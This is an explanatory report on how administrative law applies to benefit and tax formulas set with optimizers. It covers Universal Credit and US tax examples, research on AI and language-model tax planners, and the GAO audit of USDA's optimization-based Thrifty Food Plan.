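# How administrative law applies to benefit and tax formulas found by optimization

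## Benefit and tax formulas, and what administrative law asks of them

Administrative law governs how public agencies make general rules and decide individual cases, and how courts check both. It applies to welfare and tax agencies, which use formulas to calculate most of the amounts they pay out or collect. A formula here is a general rule that turns facts about a person or household into a benefit amount, a tax rate or a tax base. Legislators and officials have mostly set the numbers in these formulas by bargaining, by costing a few options, or by adjusting last year's figures. A computer can also search for them by testing many candidate formulas and keeping the one that scores best on a stated goal. The US Department of Agriculture already uses a model of this kind to set the level of the federal food benefit. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main US statute on how agencies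 act, has no special provision for formulas found this way, so its ordinary requirements apply. How hard these are to meet depends largely on what the agency does with the computer's result.

### One benefit and one tax

Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, has the usual parts of a benefit formula. Under *The Universal Credit Regulations 2013*, the calculation starts from a maximum amount, which depends on the household's make-up and housing costs. From this the agency subtracts all of the household's unearned income, and then 55% of whatever the household earns above a "work allowance". In symbols:

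award = M − U − 0.55 × (E − W)

Here M is the maximum amount, U is unearned income, E is earnings and W is the work allowance. The last term counts as zero when earnings are below the allowance, and the award cannot fall below zero. Only people with children, or with a disability or health condition that limits their work, get a work allowance. The British government's guidance page, *Universal Credit*, gives the monthly allowance as £427 for those who receive help with housing costs and £710 for those who do not.

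Suppose a single parent who gets housing help has a maximum amount of £1,000 a month (a round number for illustration) and earns £1,200. Her earnings exceed the allowance by £773. Her award is reduced by 55% of that excess, or £425.15, which leaves £574.85. Each further pound of wages leaves her 45p better off before tax, and the award runs out when she earns about £2,245. Cutting the withdrawal rate to 50% would give her roughly £39 a month more, but it would also extend the benefit to people in her position who earn between £2,245 and £2,427 and now get nothing. Anyone who designs such a formula has to trade the maximum, the allowance and the rate against one another within a budget.

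A tax schedule works in a similar way, with more rates. For 2026 the US tax agency, the IRS (2025), gives single people a standard deduction of $16,100. It then taxes the first $12,400 of taxable income at 10%, income from there to $50,400 at 12%, the next slice at 22%, and so on up to 37% above $640,600. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket, so crossing into a higher bracket does not raise the tax on the income below it (Scribner, 2026, *IRS reveals 2027 tax brackets. Find yours here*). A single filer who earns $60,000 and takes the standard deduction has $43,900 of taxable income. The tax is $1,240 on the first $12,400 and $3,780 on the other $31,500, or $5,020 in all. An Associated Press calculation in ABC News' *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit* (2026) gives the same figure for 2026, and $4,952 for the same earnings in 2027, after the yearly inflation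 adjustment.

Anyone with a payslip can do both calculations by hand. This is a large part of what lawyers mean by contestability, the practical ability of affected people to find, test and overturn an error in a decision or in the formula behind it.

### Where governments write formulas down

Congress set the income tax rates by statute. Section 1 of the tax code, in GovInfo's *Internal Revenue Code*, opens with tables whose rates run from 15% to 39.6%. Those tables are decades old and have been superseded by later amendments, so even a formula set by statute can be hard to find. The same section requires the Treasury to issue new tables every year, raising the bracket thresholds in line with a consumer price index without changing the rates. Each increase is generally rounded down to a multiple of $50. A nearby section, also in GovInfo's copy, requires the Treasury Secretary to turn the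 rates into look-up tables for some taxpayers, "in such form as he determines appropriate".

The yearly figures appear in agency guidance. The IRS (2026) adjusted almost 70 tax provisions for 2027 in Revenue Procedure 2026-35. Congress excluded some figures from these adjustments. As ABC News reported, the $25,000 cap on the deduction for tips stays where the 2025 tax law set it, so inflation will make it worth a little less each year.

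Britain keeps its benefit formula in regulations, which ministers make under powers from Parliament and can change quickly. The *Universal Credit (Work Allowance and Taper) (Amendment) Regulations 2021* cut the withdrawal rate in Universal Credit from 63% to 55% in a single line. According to the explanatory note, the finance minister announced the change on 27 October 2021, and it covered new awards from 24 November, four weeks later. For the single parent above, at today's allowance, the cut is worth about £62 a month.

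Agencies also implement all of these formulas in software, because they calculate millions of amounts. The code usually follows a legal text, and the text prevails where the two differ. Problems arise when the code is the only complete statement of the method, or when it uses a method that the legal text does not support. The second problem occurred in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income.

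### Three ways to adopt an optimizer's result

An optimizer is a program that searches many possible formulas for the one that best meets a stated goal within stated limits. The goal is to make some quantity, called the objective function, as large or as small as possible, and the limits are called constraints. Suppose a ministry wants new values for the work allowance and the withdrawal rate. Its objective function might be the number of children living below a poverty line, and its constraints might be that total spending stays at this year's level and that no household loses more than £20 a month. The optimizer tests pairs of values on data about real households, rejects those that break a constraint, and picks the pair that leaves the fewest children in poverty, say an allowance of £520 and a rate of 58%.

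Officials, not the machine, chose to count children and to cap the losses at £20. A different goal or a looser cap could have produced a different formula. Much of the legal argument concerns those choices.

A government can run the search and put the result into force as a formula published in full, which anyone can then apply by hand. The ministry's £520 and 58% would fit into the existing regulation, and a claimant could check her award as easily as before. She could not tell from the text that a computer had found the numbers, or why they are 520 and 58, so the legal questions about a published formula are mostly about where it came from.

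An opaque model is a much bigger change, because a trained model itself computes each person's amount, perhaps from hundreds of facts about them, and nobody can restate it as a short rule. Releasing the code does not solve the problem, since it may consist largely of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret. Two neighbours in nearly the same circumstances might get different amounts, and the agency could not point to any text that explains the difference.

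The numbers in a self-updating formula change whenever the optimizer runs again on new data. Tax brackets are also adjusted every year, but Congress fixed the arithmetic in advance, so a taxpayer can work out the new thresholds from the published price index, and the adjustment cannot change the rates. Rerunning an optimizer can change every number, including the rate, in a direction nobody foresaw. A self-updating formula may be readable on any given day, or it may be an opaque model.

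The legal answers depend on whether the agency adopts a fixed rate, a trained model, or a standing instruction to rerun the search every January. Agencies are used to consulting the public on a rate of 58%, but it is much less clear what they would put before the public if they proposed a model or a standing instruction.

### The general rule and the decision about one person

Setting the withdrawal rate at 55% and awarding one parent £574.85 are separate legal acts, with different procedures under US law. In the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, a rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is an agency's final disposition of any matter other than rulemaking, and adjudication is the process for making an order. The words "or particular" mean that a rule can in principle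 concern a single company or person. For benefits and taxes, though, the practical distinction is between setting the formula for everyone and applying it to one person.

A person who disputes an amount needs to know whether the error lies in the rule or in the individual decision. If the agency recorded her earnings as £1,400 when she earned £1,200, the decision is wrong, though the formula may be sound. She can prove the mistake with a payslip, and correcting it affects nobody else. If she thinks that the 55% rate is too high, or that the agency had no power to choose it, she is challenging the rule, and winning would change the payments of everyone under it. An opaque model makes the two kinds of error hard to separate because it applies one method to all claimants, as a rule does, but claimants see only the individual amounts it produces.

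The Act's definition of an agency covers authorities of the US government but excludes Congress. The tax rates in section 1 are therefore not a "rule" under the Act, and Congress did not have to consult anyone before enacting them. The Act's procedures would also not apply if Congress enacted an optimizer's formula. State welfare agencies, which run many American benefits, are subject mainly to their own states' administrative law.

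### Authority, consultation, reasons and review

An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, so how well a formula scores has no bearing on whether the agency may adopt it. A court can set aside action "in excess of statutory jurisdiction, authority, or limitations" (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Scope of review*, 2011). If an optimizer found that a 13% tax rate would do better than the current 12% one, the Treasury could not put that rate in its yearly tables, because Congress has told it to adjust the thresholds and leave the rates unchanged. British ministers have a wider power and could change the Universal Credit rate by regulation.

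Public consultation on US federal rules usually takes the form of notice and comment. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. According to the statutory text on the National Archives website, the notice must cite the legal authority for the proposal and give either its "terms or substance" or a description of the issues. The current version, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, also requires a link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words. Anyone interested may then submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider these before it adopts the rule, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. It must generally publish the final rule at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The exceptions include one for "good cause" and a benefits exemption, which is especially important here. The benefits exemption frees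 rules on loans, grants, benefits and contracts from the whole procedure, but does not mention taxes.

The reason-giving duty is a public body's legal duty to state why it decided as it did. For a rule that has gone through notice and comment, the Act requires a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. An agency that denies a person's written request must generally also give a brief statement of its grounds. Explaining an individual decision is different from explaining the rule behind it. The parent whose award is £574.85 can see from four lines of arithmetic how the formula produced that figure without learning why the rate is 55%.

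Britain has no general equivalent of notice and comment. A duty to consult arises mainly from a particular statute, a promise or a settled practice. The common law also imposes no general duty to give reasons, though courts often require them. Continental systems such as those of France and Germany tend to be stricter than the US about written reasons for individual decisions, and looser about consulting the public on general rules.

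Courts enforce all of this through judicial review. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists the grounds on which a US court can set agency action aside. They include breach of the constitution, lack of statutory authority, failure to follow the required procedure, and action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and linked its evidence to its choice, but does not design a better formula itself. The court relies on the administrative record, which is the documents and data the agency had before it when it decided, so an agency that kept no account of its objective function or constraints would have little evidence to defend its formula. The court must also consider whether an error did any harm. If an optimizer ran on out-of-date rent figures, and a second run on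 the right ones gave the same formula, the mistake would probably not be enough to overturn the rule.

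## How an optimizer arrives at a redistribution rule

Economists were deriving tax rates from a stated goal long before computers were powerful enough to search for them. James Mirrlees set out the problem in 1971. A government would like to tax people according to their ability to earn, but it can observe only what they actually earn. If it taxes high incomes heavily, able people may work less or report less income, which leaves less to redistribute. The best tax schedule balances the benefit of the revenue against the income that the tax discourages. In 2001 Emmanuel Saez rewrote the solution in terms of quantities that economists can estimate from data. His formula is now the usual benchmark for optimizers that use simulated people or real people's votes instead of algebra.

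### The top tax rate in one line

For the highest earners the formula is short:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here t is the share of each extra dollar above some high threshold that goes in tax, counting all taxes, not just income tax. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people respond to tax. If a tax rise leaves them with 1% less of each extra dollar, the income they report falls by e%. The parameter a is the average income of people above the threshold, divided by the difference between that average and the threshold. It is lower where there are more very large incomes. The value society places on an extra dollar for a top earner, compared with a dollar of public revenue, is g.

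Suppose the threshold is $600,000 and people above it earn $1.8 million on average. Then a is 1.8 divided by 1.2, or 1.5. If e is 0.25 and g is zero, the formula gives 1/1.375, a top rate of 73%. Raising that rate by one point would collect another $12,000 from the average top earner, who has $1.2 million above the threshold. But she keeps only 27 cents of each extra dollar at that rate, so losing one more cent cuts what she keeps by nearly 4%. She responds by reporting about $16,500 less income. The tax lost on that income is about $12,000, which cancels the gain. Starting from a rate of 37%, the same one-point rise would gain $12,000 and lose only about $2,600.

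Doubling e to 0.5 lowers the best rate to 57%. Keeping e at 0.25 and raising g to 0.2 gives 68%.

Officials can calculate a from tax records. The elasticity is a factual matter too, but much harder to measure, and in this example doubling it changes the answer by 16 points. It also depends partly on the law, because people respond more strongly when they have easy ways to shelter income. Data cannot settle g, so even a ministry with perfect statistics would have to choose it. If g is zero, a top earner's loss counts for nothing as long as the treasury gains, and if it is 0.2, the loss counts a fifth as much as the revenue.

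In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) give the general version of the formula, in which g and a vary with income and produce a rate for every income level. They also point out that its main weakness is treating a and e as fixed. A new tax schedule changes both, so a rate calculated from today's figures may no longer be the best one after people adjust. The formula also assumes that taxing one bracket doesn't affect earnings in another. Simulation is an attempt to drop both assumptions.

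### Simulated workers and a simulated planner

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) built a small simulated economy and used reinforcement learning to train a program to set its taxes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that score better. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. Each house earns 10 to 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A worker's reward rises with after-tax money, by less for each extra coin, and falls with effort.

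A second program, the planner, sets the tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years. The bracket boundaries are fixed, and each of the seven rates can be any multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. The planner receives data on prices, possessions and incomes but not on skill, which the government in Mirrlees's model cannot observe either. All the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

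Zheng and colleagues tried two objective functions for the planner. One averages the workers' utilities, giving more weight to poorer workers. The other multiplies productivity (the total of all incomes) by an equality score that runs from 0, when one worker holds everything, to 1, when all workers hold the same amount.

Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable. If workers face heavy taxes before they have learned to earn, they may give up working, and the planner then learns from their bad decisions. The researchers therefore introduced the burden of labour gradually, and then taxes. The early tax rates were largely random, so the workers learned to cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to optimize.

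To check the method, the team ran it in a much simpler economy, where 100 workers each make a single decision about how much to work. Saez's theory gives an exact answer there, and the optimizer's schedule closely matched it. In the richer economy, where no formula gives the answer, the optimizer did better than the Saez schedule. With four workers it scored 8% higher on the weighted average of utilities and 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The comparison was generous to Saez in one respect, because the researchers tried a wide range of elasticities and used the one that worked best. In the four-worker economy the best elasticity was about 3, while a standard statistical estimate would have been 0.87.

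Part of the gap came from trade between workers. When the tax rate in the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, although their incomes were far below that bracket. Saez's formula leaves out such effects.

The winning schedule in the four-worker economy had an odd shape, with the highest rates on middle incomes and the lowest on the brackets either side. Different grid layouts produced different shapes. Zheng and colleagues write that "it is not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" of them, which would make it hard for an agency to give reasons for adopting one. Repeated runs in the same setting gave similar but not identical schedules, so an agency may also have to explain why it chose one schedule over another that scored almost the same.

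A government could enact the seven rates from one year as a published formula. If it enacted the planner itself, the formula would be self-updating and would depend on an opaque model.

*The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a 16% gain over the Saez schedule on the trade-off between equality and productivity among simulated workers. The most useful test of the method used human players recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Even in this simple game, the optimized taxes achieved only about the same trade-off as Saez, though they still scored higher on the measure that favours the poor.

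### A rule trained on votes

The planner in the AI Economist maximizes a measure of welfare that its designers wrote down. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses players' votes instead. The team, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, used a four-player investment game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone decides how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%. A redistribution rule then divides the fund among the players.

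Familiar rules for dividing the money all have drawbacks. When everyone gets an equal share, people can benefit from others' contributions without making their own, and contributions fall over time. Returning each player's contribution, plus its growth, encourages people to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. A "liberal egalitarian" rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins that they contributed. When this rule was tested, poorer players quickly learned to give more, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat.

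To find a more popular rule, the team first recorded how people played and trained neural networks to imitate them. These virtual players also voted, and were more likely to choose the rule that paid them more relative to their starting coins, which had been the best predictor of real votes in pilot games. The optimizer then adjusted its redistribution rule to win as many virtual votes as possible. New groups of people played ten rounds under the optimizer's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a further round for money. The researchers could feed the new data back into the virtual players and repeat the process.

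The optimizer's rule won 513 of 776 votes (66.2%) against equal shares, 450 of 740 (60.8%) against the rule that returned each person's own contribution, and 951 of 1,744 (54.5%) against the liberal egalitarian rule. Where the starting coins were most unequal, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In a further experiment, 61 former players trained for about an hour as referees and earned £2 for each vote they attracted. Of 244 new players, 62.4% preferred the optimizer's rule to the human referees.

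Koster and colleagues report a total of 4,776 participants in their first three experiments, but their separate figures (756, 2,508 and 736) add up to 4,000. The missing 776 matches the number of votes in the comparison with equal shares, so the figure of 2,508 probably leaves out the participants in that comparison.

The winning rule pays people roughly in proportion to the share of their own coins that they contribute, but gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. The researchers deliberately kept the rule easy to describe. They gave the optimizer no memory of earlier rounds, so its rule could depend only on current contributions and they could plot it as a surface on a chart. A government that wanted a published formula could also require simplicity from the start, instead of trying to explain a complicated model afterwards.

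The experiment also shows that the rule an optimizer finds depends heavily on how the simulated people behave. The team trained a second rule on virtual players who simply maximized their own earnings. This rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, as one might expect of a rule designed to win a majority. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Of 736 human participants, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of real behaviour.

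A formula optimized to win votes can favor the majority at the minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of a "tyranny of the majority", but consider it less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players were in the majority. The risk is greater for disability benefits, since most voters do not receive them and might prefer a formula that cut them.

### Language models as planners

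More recent projects use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to act as the planner and often as the taxpayers too. In the system built by Karten and colleagues, a small model simulates 100 workers, each with a written persona, such as an entrepreneur who resents high taxes. The researchers drew the workers' earning power from US census data. Another copy of the model, acting as the planner, reads a summary of past results and proposes changing each of the seven federal tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. The workers then adjust their hours before the planner makes its next proposal.

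On the researchers' measure of welfare, the resulting schedule scored 93% higher than the actual US schedule, and a Saez-type schedule scored 114% higher than the US one. The abstract reports an improvement on Saez, but the Saez-type schedule scored higher in both direct comparisons of fixed schedules. It had an advantage because the researchers found it by adjusting the language model's own solution. The sizes of both gains also call for caution, because the welfare measure included a large penalty whenever the language model judged that a persona would be dissatisfied with its taxes. The scores therefore partly reflect one model's guesses about how entrepreneurs and teachers feel.

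*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months, with language models playing both the households and the government. It scored each tax system on equality multiplied by productivity. For the first 40 months, the government model's taxes scored no better than the Saez schedule or US federal taxes, but after that they scored higher than both. Inflation settled at around 8% under the model's taxes and was lower under the Saez schedule. The score did not include inflation, so the model was not penalized for it.

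*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more realistic economy, in which several governments compete for capital that can move between them. With two governments, its method reduced income inequality by 5.0% and wealth inequality by 4.9%, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and raised output by 4.1%, compared with a standard learning algorithm in the same simulation. These results indicate a better search method but provide little evidence about any existing tax code.

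Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, trained simulated households on US spending surveys and tuned the wider economy to national statistics. A language model proposes tax policies, tests them in the simulator and picks the best. When the researchers told it to maximize output, it generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes, and simulated GDP in 2025 was 8.89% higher than when the same model chose without a simulator. When they kept the model and simulator the same but changed the goal to maximizing social welfare, the model raised taxes and made them more progressive. Welfare rose by 34.40%, while GDP fell by 11.11% and hours worked by 12.39%.

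### What the simulators get wrong

Even the ranking of existing tax systems can depend on the measure. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the Saez schedule always scored higher than the US federal one on the weighted average of utilities, but the federal schedule often scored higher on equality times productivity. Partly for this reason, Rawat (2026) calls the AI Economist's result "suggestive rather than decisive" in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

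Simulated behaviour is at least as large a problem. An economy with no taxes is always the most productive in the AI Economist, but in TaxAgent it is among the least productive and has the highest unemployment. The two projects define productivity differently, but an official using them to predict the effect of a tax cut would still reach opposite conclusions. Rawat also describes a 2025 simulation by Mi and others in which an optimized schedule produced four times the GDP per head of the Saez schedule, and nineteen times that of the 2022 US federal schedule. No income tax reform could plausibly do that in a real country, so the figures probably reflect some peculiarity of the simulator.

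Training a model on real data helps, but the model can still be inaccurate about the people who matter most to a welfare agency. In the *Economic World Model*, the simulated and actual distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%. The model did less well on hours of work. It predicted no paid hours for only 7.0% of records, compared with 24.1% in the survey data. An optimizer using this model to design an out-of-work benefit would start with far too few people out of work.

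These simulators mostly leave out tax avoidance. The workers in the AI Economist did learn to move income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets, but they could not hide income, set up a company or move abroad. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) calls such simulators "naive simplifications of the real world" because they leave out clever non-compliance. A tax schedule that looks best when nobody can avoid it may raise much less money once taxpayers find ways to do so.

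Their own prototype instead looks for loopholes in tax law. It encodes a selection of corporate tax laws as logical rules and generates thousands of ways for a multinational company to arrange its subsidiaries. Arrangements with the same underlying business should leave about the same profit after tax, so a sudden jump in profit suggests a loophole. The most profitable group of arrangements relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law used in a real avoidance scheme known as the Dutch sandwich. Agencies could run a similar test on an optimized formula before adopting it, although the prototype covers only a few countries and a known scheme.

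These searches also may not find the best answer, even by the objective they were given. Rawat notes that for most of the methods he reviews, convergence means only that further training stopped changing the policy. The researchers have not proved that the schedule they found is the best one. An agency that called its formula "optimal" on this basis would be claiming too much.

### From research to government

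None of these papers reports that a government has adopted its schedule. Zheng and colleagues write that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to keep control of policy implementation.

More conventional optimizers, which do not try to simulate a whole society that learns, are closer to practical use. *Tax reform as a constrained optimization problem* (Verhagen, Schellekens and Garstka, 2025) presents one called TaxSolver. It cites a 2025 letter to the Financial Times headlined "Dutch tax tool offers chance to reverse-engineer reform", which suggests some public interest in the Netherlands but is not evidence that the Dutch government has enacted a schedule found with such a tool. The clearest case of official use is the US food benefit model, which is also a conventional optimizer.

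### The choices people make

These are the main choices that people made in each method before the search began:

| Method | What counts as a better result | How people are assumed to behave | What the method may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saez formula | The value g of a top earner's extra dollar | One elasticity, with no effects between brackets | The tax rate at a given income |
| AI Economist (Zheng and colleagues) | Utility weighted towards the poor, or equality times productivity | Workers maximize their own reward and cannot hide income | Seven rates, with fixed brackets and equal rebates |
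| Democratic AI (Koster and colleagues) | Votes, with a simple majority as the test | Imitations of recorded players, who vote by relative payout | How to divide the fund, with no memory of past rounds |
| LLM Economist (Karten and colleagues) | Utility weighted towards the poor, with a penalty for dissatisfaction | A language model acts out written personas | Seven rates, by up to 20 points at a time |
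| TaxAgent (Wang and colleagues) | Equality times average wealth, with no weight on inflation | Language models choose how much to work and spend | Tax rates within set brackets |
| Multi-group tax game (Guo and colleagues) | Output combined with equality | Households maximize utility, and capital moves towards lower taxes | Income, wealth and capital taxes, and public spending |
| Economic World Model (Mi and colleagues) | GDP, social welfare or the size of the pension fund | Households follow patterns in US survey data | The level and progressivity of income tax, or pension ages and contributions |

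## The Thrifty Food Plan, a benefit level set by an optimization model

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the successor to food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy groceries. More than 41 million people relied on it in 2021, when it cost $113.8 billion. A household's maximum benefit depends on the Thrifty Food Plan, a low-cost diet that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) works out with an optimizer. The optimizer only selects a week's food and does not simulate an economy, as some AI researchers' models do. The fullest account of how officials use it is *Thrifty Food Plan* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

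### From a diet to a dollar amount

Federal law defines the plan as the diet needed to feed a family of four made up of a man and a woman aged 20 to 50, a child aged 6 to 8 and another aged 9 to 11. USDA's optimizer produces a "market basket" for each of 15 age and sex groups, with the weekly amount and cost of each type of food. The total cost of the four baskets for this family becomes the maximum benefit for every household of four, whatever its members' ages, and USDA derives the amounts for other household sizes from it. Households with no net income get the maximum, and the rest get less. In 2019, 36% of SNAP households received the maximum.

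USDA reruns the optimizer once every several years. In between, it updates the plan's cost each month, adjusting the cost of each type of food by that food's consumer price index. The June cost, which was $939.90 a month in 2022, sets the maximum benefit for the year that starts on 1 October. The formula is published, and a claimant can check her maximum against a table.

### The same problem with two foods

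Suppose there are only two foods, beans at $1 a portion and meat at $3. People usually eat 4 portions of beans and 10 of meat, which costs $34. The optimizer has to find the basket closest to this usual diet that stays within a cost cap. If x is the number of portions of beans and y the number of portions of meat, the objective function is

(x − 4)² + (y − 10)²

and the optimizer makes it as small as possible. With a cap of $24, the answer is 3 portions of beans and 7 of meat. A portion of meat saves three times as much as a portion of beans, so the optimizer cuts three times as much of it.

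That basket holds only 10 portions. If nutritionists require at least 12, the optimizer replaces some meat with beans and chooses 6 portions of each, still for $24. Officials might object that nobody will eat so many beans, and limit them to 5 portions. No basket can then meet all three limits. The cheapest way to reach 12 portions is 5 of beans and 7 of meat, which costs $26, so officials must either relax the limit on beans or portions, or raise the cap to $26. If they raise the cap and the benefit equals it, a limit on beans meant to make the basket practical has raised the benefit by 8%.

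There is also only one basket that meets every limit at $26, so the officials could replace the objective function with a different measure of closeness to the usual diet without changing the benefit.

### The full model

The real model has over 100 equations and chooses among 95 categories of food. Its objective function measures the distance between the basket and what people eat now, and gives more weight to the categories on which people spend more. In 2021 USDA measured current eating habits using only the healthier half of each age and sex group, as ranked by the Healthy Eating Index, which scores out of 100 how well a diet follows the official dietary guidelines. These people still averaged just 54 to 62. The finished baskets for the family of four scored between 93 and 98, so they had to differ greatly from the diets used as the baseline.

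Limits on the amounts of each food group, on calories and on 25 nutrients account for much of that movement. Other constraints keep the basket practical and cheap. The constraints often conflict, and GAO noted that no basket so far has supplied the full recommended amount of every nutrient USDA used as a constraint. The 2021 baskets fell outside the recommended ranges for sodium and for vitamins D and E.

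For most of the plan's history, the optimizer could change the foods in the basket but not the size of the benefit, because officials had already decided what the basket would cost. The plan replaced the Economy Food Plan in 1975 at the same cost. USDA had described that earlier plan as a restricted diet for emergency use. In a USDA staff report, *Policy Implications of USDA Food Plans*, Hager (1980) called the cost of the Thrifty Food Plan "predetermined". When USDA reran the model in 1983, 1999 and 2006, it allowed the cost to rise only with inflation.

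### The 2021 re-evaluation

In 2018 Congress told USDA to re-evaluate the plan by 2022 and every five years thereafter, using current food prices, data on the composition of food, consumption patterns and dietary guidance. The instruction did not mention keeping the cost level. USDA's lawyers advised that the old cost freeze had been a policy of successive agriculture secretaries and that no law required it. USDA dropped the freeze and set out to find the lowest cost at which a careful shopper could buy a healthy diet. The real benefit then depended on the model for the first time, much as the cap in the two-food example depends on the limit on beans.

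The new plan cost $835.57 a month for the family of four at June 2021 prices, $145.19, or 21%, more than the previous plan adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Budget Office expected the new plan and higher food prices together to add $250 billion to $300 billion to SNAP spending between 2022 and 2031.

Some early baskets were unrealistic. In one, eggs were the only food from the meat, poultry and eggs group. The team limited eggs and certain other foods, reran the model, and kept adjusting the data and limits until the baskets looked reasonable. USDA discussed these adjustments in its published report but did not list them all.

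The way the team grouped foods by price had a much larger effect. It split categories into low-cost and high-cost groups, so that the optimizer could fill the basket from the low-cost ones, and counted a food as low-cost if its price was in the bottom 35% for its category. Without the split, the plan would have cost about 50% more than the old one, instead of 21% more. For the family of four, the difference is roughly $200 a month. The team also tried cut-offs of 25%, 50%, 65% and 75%, but USDA did not name these in the report. It defended the 35% figure only by saying that a lower cut-off would have put canned tuna and other common foods in the high-cost groups.

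USDA's published reasons for its food waste allowance differed from its internal ones. The plan has always added 5% to the cost of the basket for food that spoils or ends up as scraps. USDA's own economists told the team that the evidence did not support such a low figure, citing a study that estimated household waste at 32% overall and about 9% in the most efficient households. In the published report, USDA acknowledged estimates of 20% or more but wrote that it lacked sufficient evidence for a different figure. In an internal memo, officials wrote that the evidence did support a higher figure and called 10% "conservative". They added that an increase would conflict with USDA's aim of reducing waste, and that staying at 5% would hold down the cost of the plan. Raising the figure to 10% would have added about $40 a month to the family's benefit.

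Either figure might be defensible as policy, but a reader of the report would have thought the choice was scientific and would not have known that cost was a factor.

### Eleven decisions and their paper trail

GAO picked out 11 key decisions in the re-evaluation and scored each against its own standards for economic analysis. The standards cover whether an agency explained its choice, compared alternatives, estimated the effects, tested how sensitive the result was to its assumptions, and documented its work. On a five-step scale from "not met" to "fully met", GAO rated none of the decisions "fully met".

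| Part of the model | USDA's decision in 2021 | GAO's rating | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep the 2006 sources, but take prices from shop scanners | Approaching fully met | Too little documentation of how USDA applied the price data |
| Objective function | Change the equation | Nearly not met | No analysis of alternatives or economic effects |
| Usual diet | Count only healthier eaters | Not met | No analysis of alternatives or economic effects |
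| Dietary guidelines | Update to the 2020–2025 edition | Not met | No clear reason to keep these limits after adding separate nutrient limits |
| Nutrients | Update, and adjust some at the team's discretion | Nearly not met | No recorded reason for the choice of nutrients |
| Calories | Change the activity levels assumed for children | Nearly not met | No documented analysis of alternatives |
| Practicality | Limit or require certain foods | Not met | No documented analysis of alternatives or economic effects |
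| Cost | Drop the freeze at the 1975 level plus inflation | Nearly not met | No documented analysis of economic effects |
| Price groups | Treat the cheapest 35% as low-cost | Nearly not met | Too little support for the cut-off |
| Nutrient groups | Split foods by nutrient density | Nearly not met | The groups differed significantly only in sugar |
| Food waste | Keep the 5% allowance | Nearly not met | The report left out reasons given in the internal memo |

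Part of the explanation is that the team was rushed. It had planned to analyze data for eight months and publish in February 2022. In April 2021 USDA's leaders moved publication up to August, so that the new benefit could start on 1 October, just after a temporary pandemic increase expired. That left about two and a half months for the analysis.

The team had planned an external peer review, but USDA instead asked staff from two of its own research agencies to review the methods. Some of these reviewers had already helped with the work. They saw only the methods section, so they could not comment on the results. USDA's *Alternative Approaches for Evaluating the TFP Report Summary* describes this as peer review by experts from other USDA agencies. That is accurate, but the review fell well short of an independent check. For three of the four other influential studies that the same office published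 in 2021, outside parties had selected external reviewers.

GAO also could not find a documented, independent check of the computer code. Team members told the auditors that they had reviewed one another's programs, but they had kept no record of the reviews. A typing error in the code could change the benefit of every household in SNAP, though GAO did not report finding one.

The auditors also tested the baskets against two of USDA's looser aims, variety and convenience. The family's baskets covered 39 of the 95 food categories and included about 12% of the individual foods in the national diet data. Convenience foods made up 22% of the items, and more than half of those were breakfast cereals. USDA replied that food sold ready to eat or ready to serve accounted for over 66% of the cost. The two figures measure different things, and USDA had not defined convenience before it ran the model,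 so neither shows whether the baskets met the convenience aim.

### USDA's objections

USDA disputed much of GAO's audit, though it neither accepted nor rejected the eight recommendations outright. It argued that the re-evaluation was not an economic analysis, so GAO had used the wrong standards. GAO answered that the purpose of the re-evaluation was to calculate a cost that sets a public benefit, and that USDA had offered no standards of its own. USDA had written "N/A" when the auditors asked in December 2021 which standards applied.

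USDA also said that it had recorded all its decisions in memos based on scientific evidence, but the auditors had received memos for only four of the 11 key decisions. None of these memos recorded the final decision or who made it, and only one cited any research. USDA said its documentation compared favourably with that of earlier re-evaluations, but nobody could check this because USDA had destroyed the earlier files under its document retention policy.

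USDA called the increase "meaningful but modest" and cited research suggesting that the new benefit was still too low. GAO took no position on the size of the increase or on whether the model was valid. Its audit is therefore strong evidence that USDA explained and checked its work poorly, but it gives no reason to think that $835.57 was too high.

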